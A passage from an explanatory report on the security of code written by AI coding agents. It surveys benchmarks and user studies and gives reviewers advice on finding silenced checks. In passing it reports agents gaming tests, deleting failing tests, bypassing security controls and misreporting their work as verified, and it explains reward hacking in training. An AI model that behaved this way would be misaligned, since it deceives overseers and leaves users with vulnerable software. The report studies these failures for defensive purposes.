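| Input validation and limits | Reject malformed or excessive input | 16 | 14.6% | 83% |
| Server-side request forgery | Refuse forbidden addresses | 7 | 2.4% | 97% |
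| Information exposure | Keep secrets out of its output | 8 | 0.7% | 99% |

The rates in the bottom two rows of the table, 0.7% and 2.4%, represent one success in 144 attempts and three in 126. Each row covers only seven or eight programs, so a different selection could easily change the exact figures. But the same two families came last for every model.

Results also vary within families. In the injection family, agents produced working code without the flaw in 34.7% of attempts where input could run as an operating system command, but in only 4.9% where it could run as program code.

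Two of the paper's case studies show why the results for memory safety and information exposure differ so much. In libheif, a library for reading images, the missing function had to follow references from one image to another. A malformed file might contain an image without any references, which made the original program read memory it should not have. Five of the six agents avoided this by writing a loop that stopped when the list of references was empty. This did not require thinking about attackers, since careful code handles an empty list anyway. GPT-5.6-Sol's version crashed because it took the first item without checking that there was one.

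The other program, syft, lists the components of a piece of software. The agents had to restore a small structure that held a signing key and its password, with labels controlling how each field appears in the tool's output. In simplified form, with the agents' choice first and the repair second:

```go
Password string `yaml:"password" json:"password"`
Password string `yaml:"-"        json:"-"`
```

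All six agents labelled the password like the neighbouring fields, so syft printed it in its reports, which users publish. Claude Fable 5 ran the program, saw the new section in the report and described it as intended. No agent noted in its logs that the value is a password. The fix is simple, but an agent has no reason to make it unless it knows what the field holds and where the report will go.

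The same is true of server-side request forgery. LocalAI, a program for running AI models, can install a model from an address supplied by a user. An address that begins with `file://` refers to the server's own disk. Every agent wrote code that would read any file on that disk, including the list of user accounts, because it lacked a line confining reads to one folder. Which files are off limits depends on a policy that neither the specification nor the code stated.

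Differences between languages come largely from the kinds of flaws in each language's tasks. Agents secured 30.0% of the C tasks but only 10.4% of the PHP tasks. The C tasks mostly involved memory safety, while the PHP tasks involved injection, access control and file handling, so these rates are not evidence that C is a safer language for AI-written code.

### An importer that passed 33 checks

In one attempt, Kimi-K3 tested its code extensively without finding that a defence was missing. The task came from a Java program that manages configuration files and can export and import them as an archive of YAML files, a common text format for settings. The researchers removed the file containing the export and import service and supplied a 208-line specification. The specification required the program to parse each entry "as YAML into a mapping" but did not specify the parser settings.

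Kimi-K3 read the specification and eleven other files, then wrote a 207-line class. The usual build tool failed because it could not reach the internet, so the agent found copies of the libraries on the machine and compiled the whole source tree directly. Next it wrote a test program with 27 checks. While running it, the agent noticed that the code reported success with zero entries when given a corrupt archive, although the specification required an error. It fixed this and added more checks, and all 33 passed.

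The fault was in the line that read the YAML:

```java
new Yaml().load(text)
```

In the version of the SnakeYAML library that this program used, the default parser obeys tags that name a Java class, and creates an object of that class. An ordinary settings file has no such tags, but an attacker can upload one with an entry like this:

```yaml
theme: !!java.io.FileWriter ["/tmp/marker"]
```

Parsing this line creates a file on the server. Three hidden security tests tried different ways of creating a file, and a fourth tried to make the server contact a machine that the testers controlled. All four attacks succeeded, although the code passed all 14 hidden functional tests. Kimi-K3 spent 27 turns and about 19 minutes on the task.

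Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used a setting called `SafeConstructor`, which rejects such tags, and their code passed both sets of tests. Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 wrote the same unsafe line as Kimi-K3. DeepSeek-V4-Pro attributed its failed build to the lack of internet access, reread its file and reported that it was verified. The file had never compiled, and it called a method that does not exist.

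Kimi-K3's tests were better than many programmers would have written, and they found a bug. But all of them, including the one with the damaged archive, assumed honest users. A reviewer who read "33 checks passed" would have needed to ask whether any of the 33 was a negative test.

### More steps, more models and one more sentence

Agents that worked longer in this benchmark did not produce secure code more often, which suggests that haste alone doesn't explain insecure code. Claude Fable 5 used the fewest turns per task and had the highest functional-and-secure rate. Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 used about twice as many turns and produced working, secure code on fewer tasks. For most models, secure attempts took about as many turns as vulnerable ones. The researchers did not give the same model different amounts of time, so these results don't prove that extra work is useless. But a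 long log is not evidence of security, because an agent may spend all its retries on errors unrelated to security.

Switching models was more likely to make a difference. For 198 of the 450 tasks, at least one of the six models produced a secure solution, compared with 113 for the best single model. All six succeeded on only 19 tasks, just one succeeded on 62, and none succeeded on 252. A team that generated all six versions could not expect to reach 198, because it would have to know which solution to each task was secure.

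The experts also read the logs of 20 failed attempts by each model. In these, GLM-5.3 tended to allow everything when the specification was ambiguous, and sometimes wrote a check that nothing called. Kimi-K3 treated anything missing from the specification as unnecessary. When its own tests revealed something suspicious, it sometimes wrote that "the test is too strict" and left the code alone. Twenty failures per model are too few to establish how common each habit is. The uncalled check is particularly worth knowing about because it can be mistaken for a working defence.

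The researchers then repeated all 450 tasks with four of the models to see whether asking for secure code would help. They added a sentence that asked for an implementation "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities".

| Model | Functional-and-secure rate without the sentence | With the sentence | Vulnerable share of working code with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% | 47% |
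| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% | 56% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% | 73% |

When given a one-sentence request for security, three of the models gained between 15 and 22 points, and their functional rates barely changed. These models evidently could have written many of the missing defences the first time. But about half or more of their working code remained vulnerable. Their functional-and-secure rate reached about 50% for memory safety, path handling and deserialisation, while the rates for information exposure and server-side request forgery remained among the lowest. A general request for security does not specify which data are secret or which addresses are forbidden.

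### An agent that scored 86.7%

*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, the source of an earlier figure for failed security tests, tested Claude Code with the model Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 48 tasks, with five separate sessions per task. When the prompt told the agent to make sure its code compiled and behaved as specified, 94.2% of sessions produced working code, and 86.7% produced code that was both working and secure. The vulnerable share of working code was therefore 1 − 86.7/94.2, or 8%, compared with 72% for the best models in the Last Secure Code Benchmark.

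The researchers also tried a prompt that asked for security. The functional-and-secure rate rose slightly, to 87.9%, while the functional rate fell to 88.8%, so the vulnerable share of working code dropped from 8% to 1%. In another experiment in the study, a smaller model was given security advice, and its code rejected an ordinary list of languages in a web request because a new check was too strict. For a reviewer, this kind of failure is better than a vulnerability, because a test suite will usually catch a defence that breaks the program.

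These 48 tasks came from CWEval, a set of 119 short exercises in which a model writes a single function. Six of the 48 remained insecure in all five sessions, so repeating those tasks helped little. The study was mainly meant to promote the researchers' own method, which retrieves descriptions of likely weaknesses and writes tests for them. With it, the same model reached a functional-and-secure rate of 93.3% on these tasks. Claude Code was a competitor to that method, so the researchers had no obvious reason to make its results look good.

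### SusVibes and its leaderboard

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built the SusVibes benchmark from changes that had repaired vulnerabilities in open-source Python projects. An agent has to implement the affected feature inside the existing project, and its code is then tested for function and security. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, they report that the coding agent SWE-Agent, running Claude 4 Sonnet, produced code that passed the functional tests on 57% of tasks and both sets of tests on 11.8%, so 79% of its working solutions were insecure. Across 12 combinations of agent and model, the average rate of passing both sets was below 10%.

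Hints about likely weaknesses helped much less here than the extra sentence did in the Last Secure Code Benchmark. They raised the secure rate by only about three points and lowered the functional rate by up to seven. The models were older and the advice was different, so it is hard to tell which explains the difference.

Endor Labs, a company that sells software security products, has extended SusVibes into a public leaderboard, the *AI code security benchmark*. It uses 200 tasks from 108 projects, and its "secure" column counts only programs that also work. Endor Labs' *Is AI coding safe?* lists early entries, including Codex with GPT-5.4 at 62.6% functional and 17.3% secure. By June 2026 the best entry was Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running GPT-5.5. Hyrax (2026), another vendor, reports that this entry was 84.9% functional and 24.0% secure. In both cases, 72% of the working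 programs were vulnerable. The newer combination completed more tasks securely only because more of its code worked.

Uvik's *AI coding agent security benchmark*, a later tally of 24 leaderboard entries, lists a best secure rate of 29.0%, for Cursor with Claude Fable 5. In June, Endor Labs had published a rate of 19.0% for the same model. Each entry scores a tool and a model together, so a model's rate can vary with the tool, and it can also change when the scoring does. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) reports that Endor Labs had to re-evaluate some scores after finding that agents had copied published fixes from memory or from traces left in their workspace.

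### Veracode's pass rates

Veracode, which sells code scanners, publishes perhaps the most widely quoted figures. In its October 2026 edition, the models' average pass rate was 62%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first place with 73% (Veracode, 2026). Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) reported an average of 56% in July.

These figures cannot be used to calculate what share of working code is vulnerable, because Veracode's published method checks only whether the code is valid, not whether it does its job. In the tests for Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), a model completes 80 unfinished functions without working as an agent or receiving any advice about security. Each function has a comment describing what it should do. Veracode's own static analyser then looks for one of four flaws.

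The average also combines high pass rates for some types of flaw with low rates for others. Vonk (2026) reports in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* that models in the October edition passed 87.4% of the tasks involving weak cryptography and 83.7% of those involving SQL injection, in which input becomes part of a database command. They passed only 18% for cross-site scripting, in which input becomes part of a web page and can run there as a program, and 12.6% for log injection, in which input creates false entries in a log. Only the rate for cross-site scripting had improved noticeably since July, when it was 15%.

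Vonk also found that the four flaw types average 50.4% and the four languages 52.9%, although the headline figure is 62%. Under the method that Veracode described in spring, all three should match, because every combination of language and flaw has exactly five tasks, so no category counts more than another. There was a gap in spring too, when the four flaw types averaged 49% and the headline figure was 55%. Veracode doesn't explain the difference, but the breakdowns may include models that are excluded from the headline figure.

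The reported rise of six points is similarly uncertain. The July edition covered 11 models and the October edition 18, so some of the increase may come from the choice of models. The October announcement also compared the new record of 73% with a previous high of 68%, but Veracode (2025) had already reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini, so the record rose by one point instead of five.

### Why the results are so far apart

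The models and tools differ between these tests, but not by enough to explain why the share of vulnerable code was 8% in one and 72% in another. The prompts can't explain the gap either, because neither test's prompts mentioned security.

Most of the difference between the two benchmarks probably comes from their choice of tasks. A program in CWEval averages about ten lines, whereas even the smallest tasks in the Last Secure Code Benchmark average 155. Length alone cannot explain the difference, because agents did no worse on the larger tasks in the Last Secure Code Benchmark. A more likely explanation is that CWEval tests well-known weaknesses in short functions that consist mostly of the dangerous operation. The Last Secure Code Benchmark uses flaws that experienced programmers overlooked in real projects. It also ranked the public vulnerabilities by difficulty and drew from the hardest,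 preferring large projects and repairs that touched many files.

The measured rate of insecure code also depends on how the code is graded. Attacks used as tests check only for the flaws their writers had in mind. A static analyser checks many paths through the code at once, but it may flag code that nobody could exploit. Veracode also sells the analyser it used.

A pass rate for one type of flaw means little unless the reader knows which test produced it. In Veracode's October edition, models did far better on SQL injection (83.7%) than on cross-site scripting (18%). In the Last Secure Code Benchmark, the order was reversed, with 23.7% of the working code secure against SQL injection and 34.7% against cross-site scripting. The benchmark used few programs for these flaws, eight and six respectively. Even so, Veracode's figure does not justify assuming that AI-written database code needs little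 review.

Commercial interest does not separate the high figures from the low ones. Veracode, Endor Labs and Hyrax all sell something to people who worry about insecure code. SusVibes, built by academic researchers, produced some of the lowest figures, and Veracode's figures are higher than those of the Last Secure Code Benchmark. The vendors' commercial interest gives readers more reason to distrust their headlines and recommendations than to ignore their measurements.

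In 2021, researchers found that about 40% of Copilot's completions on security-relevant tasks were vulnerable. Wu and colleagues are among those who still cite this figure.

### From test tasks to ordinary code

These percentages don't measure how often ordinary AI-written code is insecure, because every task in the Last Secure Code Benchmark contains a place where a security mistake is possible and where someone has made one. Much ordinary code contains no such place. For example, a function that sorts a list of names for display has few opportunities to let an attacker in.

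If, for illustration, one change in ten involved a place like those in the benchmark, and an agent got 72% of them wrong, about 7% of all its changes would be insecure in this way. A low rate per task can still mean a high risk for an application. If an application has ten places that need a defence, and an agent omits each defence with a probability of 8%, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.92^10, or 57%. This assumes that the omissions are independent, which they probably are not, but the risk still grows with the number of places.

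The benchmark can undercount insecure programs because its security tests look for one known flaw in each, and an agent may have introduced others. It can also overstate the risk for new projects. The models may have seen the original projects during training, and the experts found that some agents had reproduced the vulnerable version from memory, which can't happen in a new project because there is no original.

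A reviewer can still use the figures if the code under review resembles the code in the tests. If a change handles archives, web addresses, permissions or secrets in a real project, the Last Secure Code Benchmark is the closer match, and the reviewer should expect a defence to be missing until they find evidence of one. For a short function with one familiar danger, 8% is a more reasonable starting point. The absolute rates will go out of date as models improve. Veracode's October edition already includes GPT-6-Sol, while the Last Secure Code Benchmark tested GPT-5.6-Sol.

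Studies of real-world code avoid the artificial choice of tasks, but they can only cover code that people disclose as AI-written. In *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, published in 2025, Schreiber and Tippe collected 7,703 files on GitHub that named an AI tool as their source, usually ChatGPT. They ran the static analyser CodeQL on the files and found no recognised weakness in 87.9% of them. This is far better than the benchmark results, partly because many of the files did nothing risky. But a clean scan is weaker evidence of security than a failed attack, because an analyser cannot detect that syft's password field is a secret or that a certain customer should not see a certain invoice. People who credit ChatGPT in a file may also be unrepresentative, and those files came from older models.

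Vibe Security Radar, a project by researchers at Georgia Tech, traces published vulnerabilities back to the changes that introduced them and looks for signs of an AI tool, such as a line naming the tool as co-author. The researchers counted six cases in January 2026, 15 in February and 35 in March. The count misses undiscovered flaws, as well as flaws in code whose author removed these signs or used a tool that leaves none. It also cannot be turned into a failure rate, because nobody knows how much AI-written code was in use. The increase could mean that AI-written code was becoming less secure, or that there was more of it and more people were searching it for flaws.

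## What changes when a model does the retrying

Benchmarks test finished code, but an agent introduces the faults earlier, as it writes, runs and edits the code until nothing fails. Programmers worked this way long before language models, but an agent does it faster, and often nobody reads its edits.

### The loop

A coding agent works in rounds:

1. The model writes or edits some code.
2. The agent runs a command, such as a compiler, a test suite or the program itself.
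3. The agent adds the output, including any error message, to the text that the model reads next.
4. The model makes another edit, and the agent runs the command again.
5. The loop ends when nothing fails and the model reports that it has finished, or when the agent runs out of turns.

People who vibe code with a chat tool often do the third step themselves, by pasting the error message into the chat.

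Suppose an agent had written the archive service described earlier. The first run might fail because the `requests` library isn't installed, so the agent installs it. The second might fail because a function returns the wrong type, so the agent corrects it. Then the test server's certificate causes an error. The agent could set up the test run to trust that one certificate, or add `verify=False` to the program, as the human programmer did. The test passes either way, and the loop ends. The agent never deals with hostile file names in the archive or with internal web addresses, because neither makes a command fail.

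The loop has removed two faults and may have created a third, while two missing defences have gone unnoticed. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) examines how often such flaws occur in real software. The researchers collected open-source projects in which Claude Code or the app-building service Lovable had written at least 90% of the code, and picked 200 web applications at random from the 984 that were live online. AI auditors searched the code, and two of the researchers confirmed each flaw. They found 1,186 vulnerabilities, and 182 of the 200 applications had at least one.

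The researchers read the code, its comments and its change history to work out how each flaw had arisen. For 70 of the flaws, they also restored the project to its state before the flaw and gave an agent running GPT-5.6-Terra a short, non-expert request for the same feature, three times per flaw.

| How the flaw arose | Vulnerabilities | Reruns in which it came back |
|---|---|---|
| The code needed a protection that the request did not mention | 658 | 16 of 66 |
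| The design only had to work as a demonstration | 174 | 13 of 42 |
| A protection covered some parts of the program and not others | 110 | 4 of 30 |
| An edit cleared an error by weakening a protection | 100 | 13 of 27 |
| The agent left a step to a user who did not know about it | 72 | 1 of 12 |
| A temporary shortcut stayed in | 50 | 6 of 21 |
| The code relied on something that does not exist | 13 | not tested |
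| The instructions themselves were insecure | 9 | 1 of 12 |

Models often invent functions or settings, but Deng and colleagues explain that there were only 13 cases because most such inventions break the program and somebody then corrects them. The rest had caused no obvious error. In one application, the code called `crypto.createCipherGCM`, a function that Node.js does not have. The call failed, but the surrounding code caught the error and carried on, so the application stored secrets without effective encryption. Because the loop is good at removing faults that cause obvious errors, the faults left in code that has been through it are mostly ones that cause no obvious error.

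More than half of the flaws (658) were missing defences, such as a missing permission check or outside text inserted into a web page unescaped. The 100 flaws in the fourth row were silenced checks. In one case, after the login service returned an error, the agent got the login page to work by adding a second login route with a user name and password written into the code. Deng and colleagues rated 77% of the silenced checks as high or critical in severity, compared with 58% of the missing defences.

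The true number of silenced checks is probably higher than 100. An agent may try five edits before it saves a change to the project's history, and the history then contains only the last one. Someone who later reads a weak login route cannot tell that it began as a way around an error.

Silenced checks were also the flaws most likely to return in the reruns, appearing in 13 of 27. This rate is rough because it comes from only nine flaws. In the other 14 reruns, the agent built the same feature without the flaw, so it did not have to weaken anything.

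### What people do while the model retries

Andrej Karpathy, a computer scientist and OpenAI co-founder, coined the term "vibe coding" in a February 2025 post quoted in *Exploring Student-AI Interactions in Vibe Coding* (Geng, Mulla and colleagues, 2025). "When I get error messages I just copy paste them in with no comment," he wrote, adding that this usually worked. If it didn't, he worked around the bug or asked for random changes until it disappeared. He no longer read the code and considered the method fine for "throwaway weekend projects".

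Even people who say they are vibe coding tend to check more than that. Sarkar and Drosos (2025), in *Vibe coding*, analysed eight and a half hours of video in which programmers built software this way and explained what they were doing. The programmers scanned the generated code quickly, tried out the application, and sometimes edited the code by hand. They debugged partly by asking the model and partly by traditional means. They were probably more careful than most, because they all already knew how to program and the researchers chose videos with plenty of spoken reflection.

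The students Geng and colleagues observed were closer to Karpathy's description. The researchers gave 19 computing students an hour to build a budgeting website with Replit, a service that writes the code and hides it by default. Of the students' 377 prompts, 61% asked Replit to fix a bug. They tried out the site 1,093 times, but only 26 of these attempts used an odd input such as a negative number or an empty field. Nobody wrote a unit test. More experienced students wrote more precise prompts and looked at the code more often, but even they seldom read much of it. Geng and colleagues suspect that many students didn't try anything unusual because they were busy getting basic features to work. This is a plausible reason why hostile inputs go untested in general, since people leave them until last and stop before reaching them.

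*Programming by Chat* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) classified 74,998 messages that 899 developers had sent to the assistants in Cursor and GitHub Copilot. About 24% of the messages reported that something was broken, and 8.8% contained a pasted error log. Only 4% asked the assistant to evaluate code or its output. In a fifth of the longer conversations, reporting failures was the main activity. These developers mostly described symptoms and left the diagnosis to the model. They may have read more code than the logs suggest, since they could read it without sending a message. But the messages show that a new round usually starts with something the developer can see.

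Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2025), in *Vibe Coding in Practice*, reviewed 101 blog posts, articles and forum threads and found 132 passages about how people check AI-written code. In 48 of them (36%), people skipped testing and review. In another 24 they trusted the code without checking it, in 13 they left the checking to the AI, and in 38 (29%) they tested or edited the code themselves. The widely cited 36% does not measure how many developers skip checks, because it is a share of passages, one article could supply several, and the study excluded accounts by experienced developers who had supervised the model closely and skipped nothing. A larger review, *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), found the cycle of prompting, running and pasting back errors in 57% of its 172 sources on working methods, but it also found more checking than the original idea of vibe coding implies.

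### Professionals who keep control

*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) reports on 45-minute observations of 13 developers working with agents, each with at least three years' professional experience, and a survey of 99 more. Nine of the 13 reviewed every change the agent made. The developers also kept the rounds short. Two had plans of about 70 steps, but never let the agent carry out more than six at once. In the survey, developers said they had to modify the agent's code about half the time.

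The three exceptions among the 13 did not necessarily read the code, although they watched the agent's decisions and tested the results. All three were working outside their own field, and one was building a login system. People are least able to read code, and least likely to notice what is missing from it, in a field they do not know.

People have a reason to be careful when a researcher is watching, and the survey reached only people active around AI projects on GitHub. But the contrast with the students is too large for these limitations alone to explain. Both kinds of user evidently exist. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, found that in most sessions the agent wrote either all of the code or none of it. The share of vibe coding was rising, and the vibe-coded work was substantially less safe. A reviewer therefore cannot assume that the person who submitted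 a change has read it, even at a company of professionals.

### The password task, with an assistant

In the earlier experiments, students and freelancers rarely protected passwords unless somebody asked them to. In *The AI tool can't make it any worse* (2026), Yardim, Serafini and colleagues repeated the task with AI assistants available. They hired 80 freelancers in 2024, told them it was a study, and divided them into four groups of 20. One group received no special instruction, one had to use an AI tool, one had to store the passwords securely, and one had to do both. They used the same seven-point scale as the earlier experiments, with six points as the industry standard.

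| Instruction | Hashed the passwords in the first version | Reached six points in the first version | Average score, first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 of 20 | 4 | 1.3 |
| Use an AI tool | 2 of 20 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Store passwords securely | 16 of 20 | 10 | 4.0 |
| Both | 14 of 20 | 9 | 3.3 |

Asking people for security made a large and statistically significant difference, whether or not they were told to use AI. Telling them to use AI made no significant difference by itself. In the group that had to use AI and was told nothing about security, 15 people used an assistant. They asked it for working code and got it, but 13 of them handed in a first version with no hashing.

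It is harder to say whether assistants help once somebody has mentioned security. In the group with both instructions, all 13 people who used an assistant hashed the passwords, while six of the seven who did not use one left them unprotected. But the researchers did not decide who in this group used AI, and those seven people had already ignored one instruction, so they may just have been less careful. Similarly, when the researchers asked people who had left passwords unprotected to fix this, seven of the 12 AI users in the second group reached six points, and none of the five non-users did. Eight of the 80 freelancers ended the study with Base64, and only two of them had used an assistant. These results suggest that an assistant can supply knowledge its user lacks, provided the user asks.

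The researchers had also run a smaller study with 21 students in 2023, recording their screens. One student asked ChatGPT about checking passwords and received an answer that also recommended bcrypt. The student adopted every suggestion except that one. Another student, who unlike the first had been told to store the passwords securely, got working bcrypt code from ChatGPT but could not import the library. The student then wrote, "I cannot add libraries. How would I hash a password", and received a fast hash with no salt, so the import error unintentionally led to weaker protection.

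These results are better than those of a 2023 experiment by Perry and colleagues, summarised by Yardim and colleagues, in which 47 students and professionals used an early OpenAI model. Participants wrote less secure solutions with the assistant's help, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Those who distrusted the assistant and worded their requests precisely did better. The assistants of 2023 and 2024 were chatbots from which people copied code, so neither study shows how secure a present-day agent's code would be. Models still tend to add defences only when asked, since the best ones in the Last Secure Code Benchmark also left out most defences that the specification did not mention.

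### When passing the test earns the reward

Models may learn to silence checks during training. Developers commonly train a coding model by letting it attempt a task many times and running tests on each attempt. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail, and training makes the choices in rewarded attempts more likely.

If a model makes 100 attempts at a hard task, five might repair the fault, ten might change the test so that it cannot fail, and 85 might fail. The 15 passing attempts all earn the same reward, so two thirds of the total goes to tampering with the test. Developers can prevent this tampering by keeping the tests where the model cannot edit them. But the model can also write a program that recognises the test's inputs and returns the expected answers, so developers also need tests that the model never sees. A missing defence affects the reward only if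 one of the tests attacks the program, so training on ordinary tests does not reward the model for adding the defence.

Users have noticed the result. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and found 6,623 descriptions of an agent going about a task in a way its user did not want. In 127 of them, the agent only made it look as if it had succeeded. For example, one user asked an agent to make failing tests pass, and it marked them to be skipped. In another 88, the agent bypassed or disabled a security control, and in 679 it misreported what it had done.

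Such posts cannot show how common the behaviour is, so the researchers described the failures to 73 experienced users. Four of the 17 people who rated false success had experienced it, and five of the 17 who rated bypassed security controls had experienced that. These numbers may be too low, because participants considered the most serious failures the hardest to notice.

Agents sometimes produce insecure code even after identifying the risk. In the reruns by Deng and colleagues, which covered eight combinations of model, prompt and tools, the original flaw came back 434 times. In 90 of these cases (21%), the agent identified the risk in its log. It often left a warning or a comment but still delivered the insecure code.

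### Does more revision make code safer?

An agent can revise a program dozens of times in an afternoon. Some evidence suggests that the code becomes less safe as it is revised, although it would become safer if each revision had an independent chance of fixing a flaw.

The 110 flaws that Deng and colleagues traced to uneven protection all came from revision. In one application, an agent added a check for a valid access key to a new group of web addresses:

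```js
app.use('/api/v1', validateApiKey, v1Router)
app.post('/whisper-transcribe', handler)
```

The first line protects everything under `/api/v1`. The second, older line has no such check, and neither did ten similar addresses. In the opposite case, an agent added a new route that bypassed a protection used everywhere else in the program. Both versions work for honest users, so the loop gives the agent no reason to revisit the code.

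Revision can also break ordinary functions. *FlowCheck* (2026) had three AI systems build four small applications in four stages: a first version, an added feature, a reorganisation of the code and a changed feature. It found 23 functional failures, with at least one for every application and every system. It did not test security, but an agent that loses a feature while reorganising code can lose a security defence in the same way, and users are unlikely to notice that the defence is missing.

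Neither study measures whether a program has more flaws after ten revisions than after one. Deng and colleagues found that larger applications had more vulnerabilities, from about two in those with up to 5,000 lines to about 12 in those with more than 20,000, but fewer per thousand lines (0.22, compared with 0.85 in the smaller ones). Each application was examined only once, so the figures do not show how any of them changed over time.

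Whether the code contains the flaw also depends partly on chance. When the researchers gave the agent the same task three times with the same settings, in 22% of cases the flaw appeared in some of the results but not others. An agent that rewrites a file may therefore leave out a defence that the earlier version had, even if the request has not changed, so a review of the earlier version does not cover the new one.

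### The same habit in people and in models

Much of this would have been familiar to Gutmann in 2002. Programmers who could not start OpenSSL's random number generator fed it a constant string, much as an agent that could not get past a login error added a fixed password. Models also leave passwords unprotected until somebody asks for protection, as people did. Both stop when the code appears to work, so they can miss security flaws that don't cause an error.

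Speed and volume change when a model does the retrying. In the large collection from which Deng and colleagues drew their sample, half of the applications had more than 8,254 lines of code, and half went from the first saved change to the last in less than nine days. An application at both medians would have grown by about 1,000 lines a day. Few people could read that much code carefully every day, let alone check what is missing around each line. In a vibe-coded project, possibly nobody has seen an error or the edit that silenced it, whereas a programmer who silences an error by hand has at least seen the error and typed the edit.

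Memory is another difference, though a smaller one than it may seem. Deng and colleagues found 50 temporary shortcuts that had become permanent, and rated 90% of them high or critical. In simplified form, one login route contained this:

```js
const user = await storage.getUserByEmail(email)
// TODO: check the password. For now, just log them in.
req.login({ userId: user.id }, done)
```

The application's database had no column for passwords when the agent wrote the login code, so anyone who knew a user's email address could log in as that user. Nobody returned to the code later. People forget such shortcuts too, as did the five app developers who had switched off certificate validation for a test server. But a person may remember the shortcut later, while an agent that starts a new session can take it into account only if its instructions or the files it opens mention it. Tang and colleagues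 observed that some developers have their agents keep written plans and progress notes partly for this reason.

Models respond better than people to a small hint. In the reruns with a short prompt, the original flaw came back in 54 of 210 runs. When the prompt also said that the code should be ready for production, the flaw came back in 23. For the missing defences, the number fell from 16 of 66 to 4. Written security instructions for the agent worked about as well, and the flaw came back in 25 of 210 runs. The freelancers of 2019 needed a direct request for secure passwords, and most still fell short of the standard.

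The prompt's wording matters in ways that are hard to guess. Asking the agent to review its own changes hardly helped (the flaw came back in 50 of 210 runs), and neither did switching to the stronger GPT-5.6-Sol (55 runs). A more professional prompt, with detailed technical instructions but no security requirement, did much worse, and the flaw came back in 96 runs. Based on the logs, Deng and colleagues think the agent followed the detailed instructions more literally and used less of its own judgement. A reviewer should not take a careful specification as evidence that the code is safe if the specification leaves out security, even though such care is normally a good sign in a software project.

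## Reviewing a change for errors that were silenced

Silenced checks leave traces, so it makes sense to look for them before starting the harder search for defences that nobody wrote. The reviewer needs the change itself and, if possible, a record of the errors that came up during its development.

### Matching each error to the edit that ended it

Coding agents usually log every command they run along with its output, and continuous integration servers keep the output of failed builds. From these a reviewer can list the errors and find the edit after which each one stopped appearing. For the agent-written version of the archive service described earlier, the list might look like this:

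| Error | Edit after which it stopped | Effect of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| `No module named 'requests'` | Installed `requests` | The library is now there |
| The function returns nothing but should return a list | Added `return archive.getnames()` | The function now returns the list |
| `certificate verify failed: self-signed certificate` | Added `verify=False` | The program no longer checks the certificate |

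The third edit is the suspicious one because the server still has the same certificate, which no recognised authority has signed. For each edit, the reviewer can ask whether the original problem is still there but no longer produces an error.

An agent's closing summary is a poor substitute for the log. *AgentLens* (2026) reports that agents overstated their checks, or left them impossible to verify, in 13 of 32 reviewed sessions. Some reported clean checks after the log had shown a failure, and others reported a successful build without having run one. Thirty-two sessions are too few to establish a rate, but *SWE-chat* also found that agents rarely signal uncertainty and that users typically catch errors only by inspecting the output. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes an agent that deletes two failing tests with the commit message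 "remove flaky tests" and then reports that all tests pass, which is true only because the failing tests no longer exist.

Often there is no log, and the project's history contains only the last of several attempts. The reviewer then has to search the change for edits that are known to make errors disappear. Two commands find many of them:

```sh
git diff main...HEAD | grep -nE '^\+.*(verify=False|except Exception|as any|: any|@ts-ignore|noqa|nosemgrep|NOSONAR|skip|\|\| true|"\*")'
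git diff main...HEAD | grep -nE '^-.*(assert|expect\()'
```

The first lists suspicious lines that the change adds, and the second lists test assertions that the change removes. Both will include harmless lines and miss anything written in an unusual way, such as the empty Android method that accepted every certificate.

### Edits that make errors disappear

| Edit | Error it removes | Protection lost | Proper repair | When the edit is legitimate |
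|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate validation switched off | Certificate error, often from a test server | Proof that the program has reached the right server | Make the test run trust the test server's certificate | In a throwaway diagnostic script that handles no secrets |
| Catch-all handler that returns success | Crash or failed test | The caller's knowledge that a step failed | Catch only the expected exception and report the failure | The step is optional, such as a usage counter, and the handler logs the failure |
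| Type escape, such as `any` | Type error | Type checking wherever the code uses that value | Correct the type, or check the value when it arrives | During a migration from JavaScript, or when a library's published types are wrong |
| Linter or scanner suppression | Warning | The rule, for one line or a whole file | Change the code | The warning is false, and the comment names one rule and gives the reason |
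| Wildcard permission | "Access denied" | A limit on what an intruder can do with the program's credentials | Allow the one action that failed, on the one resource it needs | In a temporary test account that contains nothing of value |
| Skipped, deleted or weakened test | Failing test | Evidence that the behaviour is still right | Repair the code | The requirement has changed, or the feature is gone |
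| Downgraded dependency | Error that came with a newer version | Security fixes and stricter defaults | Adapt the code to the newer version | The newer version has a confirmed bug, and the older one has no known vulnerability |
| Build step whose failure no longer counts | Failed build | Everything that the step checks | Repair what the step reports | The step is new, and the team has agreed a date for enforcing it |

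Most legitimate cases have a limit, such as a single line, a test account or a date. An edit with neither a limit nor a stated reason is worth asking the author about, even though it may turn out to be harmless.

Downgrades are easy to overlook because they may not change any code. If the archive service ran on Python 3.14, the default extraction filter would raise an error when an archive entry led outside the target folder. Python 3.11 doesn't apply that filter by default, so downgrading to it would remove the error and let the attacker write a file outside the folder. A reviewer who sees a version number go down should read the release notes for every version in between.

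### Handlers that hide a failure

A catch-all handler is most dangerous around a security decision:

```python
def may_view(user, invoice):
    try:
        return permissions.check(user, invoice)
    except Exception:
        return True
```

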